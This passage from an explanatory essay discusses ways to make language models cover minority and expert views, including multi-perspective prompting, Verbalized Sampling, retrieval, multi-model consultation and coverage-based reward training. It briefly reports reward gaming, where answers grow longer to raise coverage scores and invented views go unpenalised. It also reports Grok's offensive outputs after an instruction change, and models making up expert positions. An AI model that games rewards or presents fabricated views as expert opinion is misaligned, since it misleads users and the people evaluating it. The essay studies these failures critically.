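More coverage isn't always better for readers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) notes that coverage scores always improve as an answer includes more perspectives, even though adding one group's view may lower another group's approval and longer answers are harder to read. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief.

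### Asking for several views

The simplest way to give minority views more room is to ask the model for several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) scored answers about social situations by how well they expressed a reference list of perspectives. Explicitly asking for several perspectives raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 21.0 to 27.3 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with such a request, so even a much larger model missed many of the listed views.

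Zhang and colleagues propose a more elaborate request called Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks for several responses, such as five, and the probability of each. They argue that post-training pushes a model towards the most typical reply to each kind of request. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke, but the typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set that resembles the training data. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the probabilities it gave were close to how often each state appears in a large web corpus.

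Verbalized Sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on poems by Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. After preference training, the model's poems kept 23.8% of the base model's variety with ordinary requests and 66.8% with Verbalized Sampling. The basic version of the method lowered writing quality somewhat, mainly in smaller models.

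It is less clear that the probabilities are necessary. When human raters scored the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, single requests scored 1.83, plain lists 2.93 and Verbalized Sampling 3.01, so a plain list provided nearly all the gain. For stories, a plain list hardly helped (2.76, against 2.74 for single requests), while Verbalized Sampling reached 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% when it was asked to list them all and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a smaller Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

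None of these tests used expert disputes. Restoring the training distribution is mostly harmless for jokes, but in an expert dispute it can also restore popular errors. In the invented case, reward training left A, the popular error, with 6.2% of answers and C with 2.6%. If Verbalized Sampling worked perfectly, it would bring C back to 12.2% but also A to 29.3%, so more than half of what it restored would be the error. Asking for the views of researchers in the field, with an estimate of how many hold each, would suit an expert dispute better.

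### Naming a school or an author

Users can also name the view they want. In the earlier calculation, a technical phrase that is 20 times more common in C's literature raised C's probability to 73.5%. A vague request for dissent can lower it. Suppose the phrase "what the experts won't tell you" is ten times more common in A documents than in B documents, and three times more common in C documents than in B documents. The shares become 75.5% for A, 15.1% for B and 9.4% for C, so asking for dissent this way makes the user less likely to get expert dissent.

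Something similar may have happened to Grok in 2025. According to Skeptical Science, xAI told the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Grok soon made antisemitic insinuations and called itself "MechaHitler". Hausfather attributes this to the instruction also bringing in the racist and other offensive views that self-described politically incorrect text often contains.

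Naming a group risks stereotypes. Sourati and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the thoughts of a person with impaired vision on immigration, began by saying that it could not visually observe the border. The earlier comparison with philosophers found similar caricatures of specialists. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels obscure differences within a group. Naming an author is safer than using a broad label because a user can check the model's account against what the author wrote.

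### Choosing the sources or the models

Retrieval also increases the range of claims in answers, and it lets a user choose where those claims come from. If a tool drew ten documents at random from the 290 that state B or C after filtering, it would miss C about 15% of the time. Choosing five papers from each school guarantees that C appears, but it also presents the model with a 50/50 split, so the user or developer who picks the sources has to tell the model how common each view is. Unlike rewording the question, retrieval can supply C even if the model never learned it.

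Consulting several models may bring in more viewpoints. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the coverage score rose from 0.39 to 0.69. Some of that gain probably comes from having more answers rather than different models, and the study doesn't compare the result with eight answers from one model.

*MillStone* (2025) asked nine models to take sides on controversial issues. They were nearly unanimous on 26 issues (24.3%), and on 21 of those almost every answer supported the same side. A second opinion from another model would have added little on those 26 issues. The models differed sharply on others. Seven overwhelmingly favoured withdrawing the US penny from circulation, while Llama 3.1 8B favoured keeping it every time. Llama's answer adds variety, but one small model's preference isn't evidence of a school of thought. If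 five models each gave C in 2.6% of answers, asking all five a plain question would turn up C only about 12% of the time. Asking one of them directly for the main expert objection to B would probably work better.

### Training a model to cover more views

Fu and colleagues went further and trained models to give several perspectives without being asked. Each training answer lists its perspectives and then summarises them. A program matches each perspective to at most one entry in the reference list, and the reward is roughly

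$$R=1.5\times\text{coverage}+0.3\times\text{uniqueness}+\text{format}$$

Coverage is the share of the reference list that the answer matches, and uniqueness is the share of the answer's perspectives that don't repeat one another. Format adds up to 0.2 for a correct layout. The researchers also tested the models on an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, with another model as the judge.

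| System | Study's own test (out of 100) | Outside benchmark (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism, which combines several models | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly improved the small model, and the gain carried over to different questions. But its lead over GPT-5.4 disappeared on the outside benchmark. Part of that lead may have come from learning the style and content of the study's own reference lists. A language model generated the reference perspectives and people then reviewed them, so matching them is only indirect evidence that a model covers what people think.

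The reward could also be gamed. Without the uniqueness term, a model learned to make its answers longer and longer to gain coverage, and adding the term stabilised their length. But no part of the reward penalises a view that nobody holds. If the reference list contains views B and C, an answer that gives both earns full marks, even if it adds an invented view D, as long as D differs from the others. If the list also contains A, an answer that omits A loses marks. A version for expert views would need a list written by experts and a penalty for views that aren't on it.

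The preference training on philosophers' answers pushed every simulated philosopher towards the more common reply. Rewarding a whole set of views at least avoids this problem, because an answer that includes C can earn a higher reward even if few people hold C.

### What it shows when a view comes back

These methods can also help to locate where C was lost. If a model omits C from its default answer but describes it accurately on request, it learned C in training, and a later step left it out. Better prompts or changes to post-training could then bring C back without any new documents. Similarly, *Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* argues that models encode a great deal of contrarian and heterodox knowledge that standard ways of choosing tokens hide from users, and it proposes a different way of generating text to reach it.

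The test is only informative if the request doesn't supply the answer. If a user explains C's main argument and asks for more, the model may just rephrase it, and a model with web search may have just looked C up. The request should therefore give only C's name or a leading author, with search turned off, and the tester should look for details that the name doesn't suggest. Asking about a school that doesn't exist is a useful control. If the model describes that school just as confidently, its account of C is weaker evidence.

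Suppose a model is equally likely to have learned C or not. A model that learned C gives a recognisable account 90% of the time, and one that didn't guesses a passable account from the name 30% of the time. A success then raises the probability that the model learned C to 75%. If the tester instead asks for specific details, a model that learned C supplies them 60% of the time and a guesser 2% of the time. A success then raises the probability to 97%, but a failure still leaves a 29% chance that the model learned C.

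A failure is therefore harder to interpret. C may have been absent from the corpus or too rare in it for the model to learn. Or the model may have stored C but fail to recall it when asked directly, as large models often did with facts from Wikipedia. Testers can try other wordings, let the model reason first, or give it the opening of one of C's papers to continue. Also testing the base model would help to show whether post-training made C harder to recall.

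A model's ability to list varied views on request is also weak evidence that it learned those views. If a user asks for five expert positions on a question that has only two, the model may make up the other three. Sourati and colleagues warn that pushing a model too far from its training distribution can make hallucination more likely. In the earlier comparison with newspaper essays, many of the arguments that models produced when asked for variety matched none of the human writers' arguments. Some of those may be good new arguments, but nobody should report them as expert views. It is safer to let the model answer that there are only two serious positions, and to ask for a named supporter and a publication for each, which the user can check.
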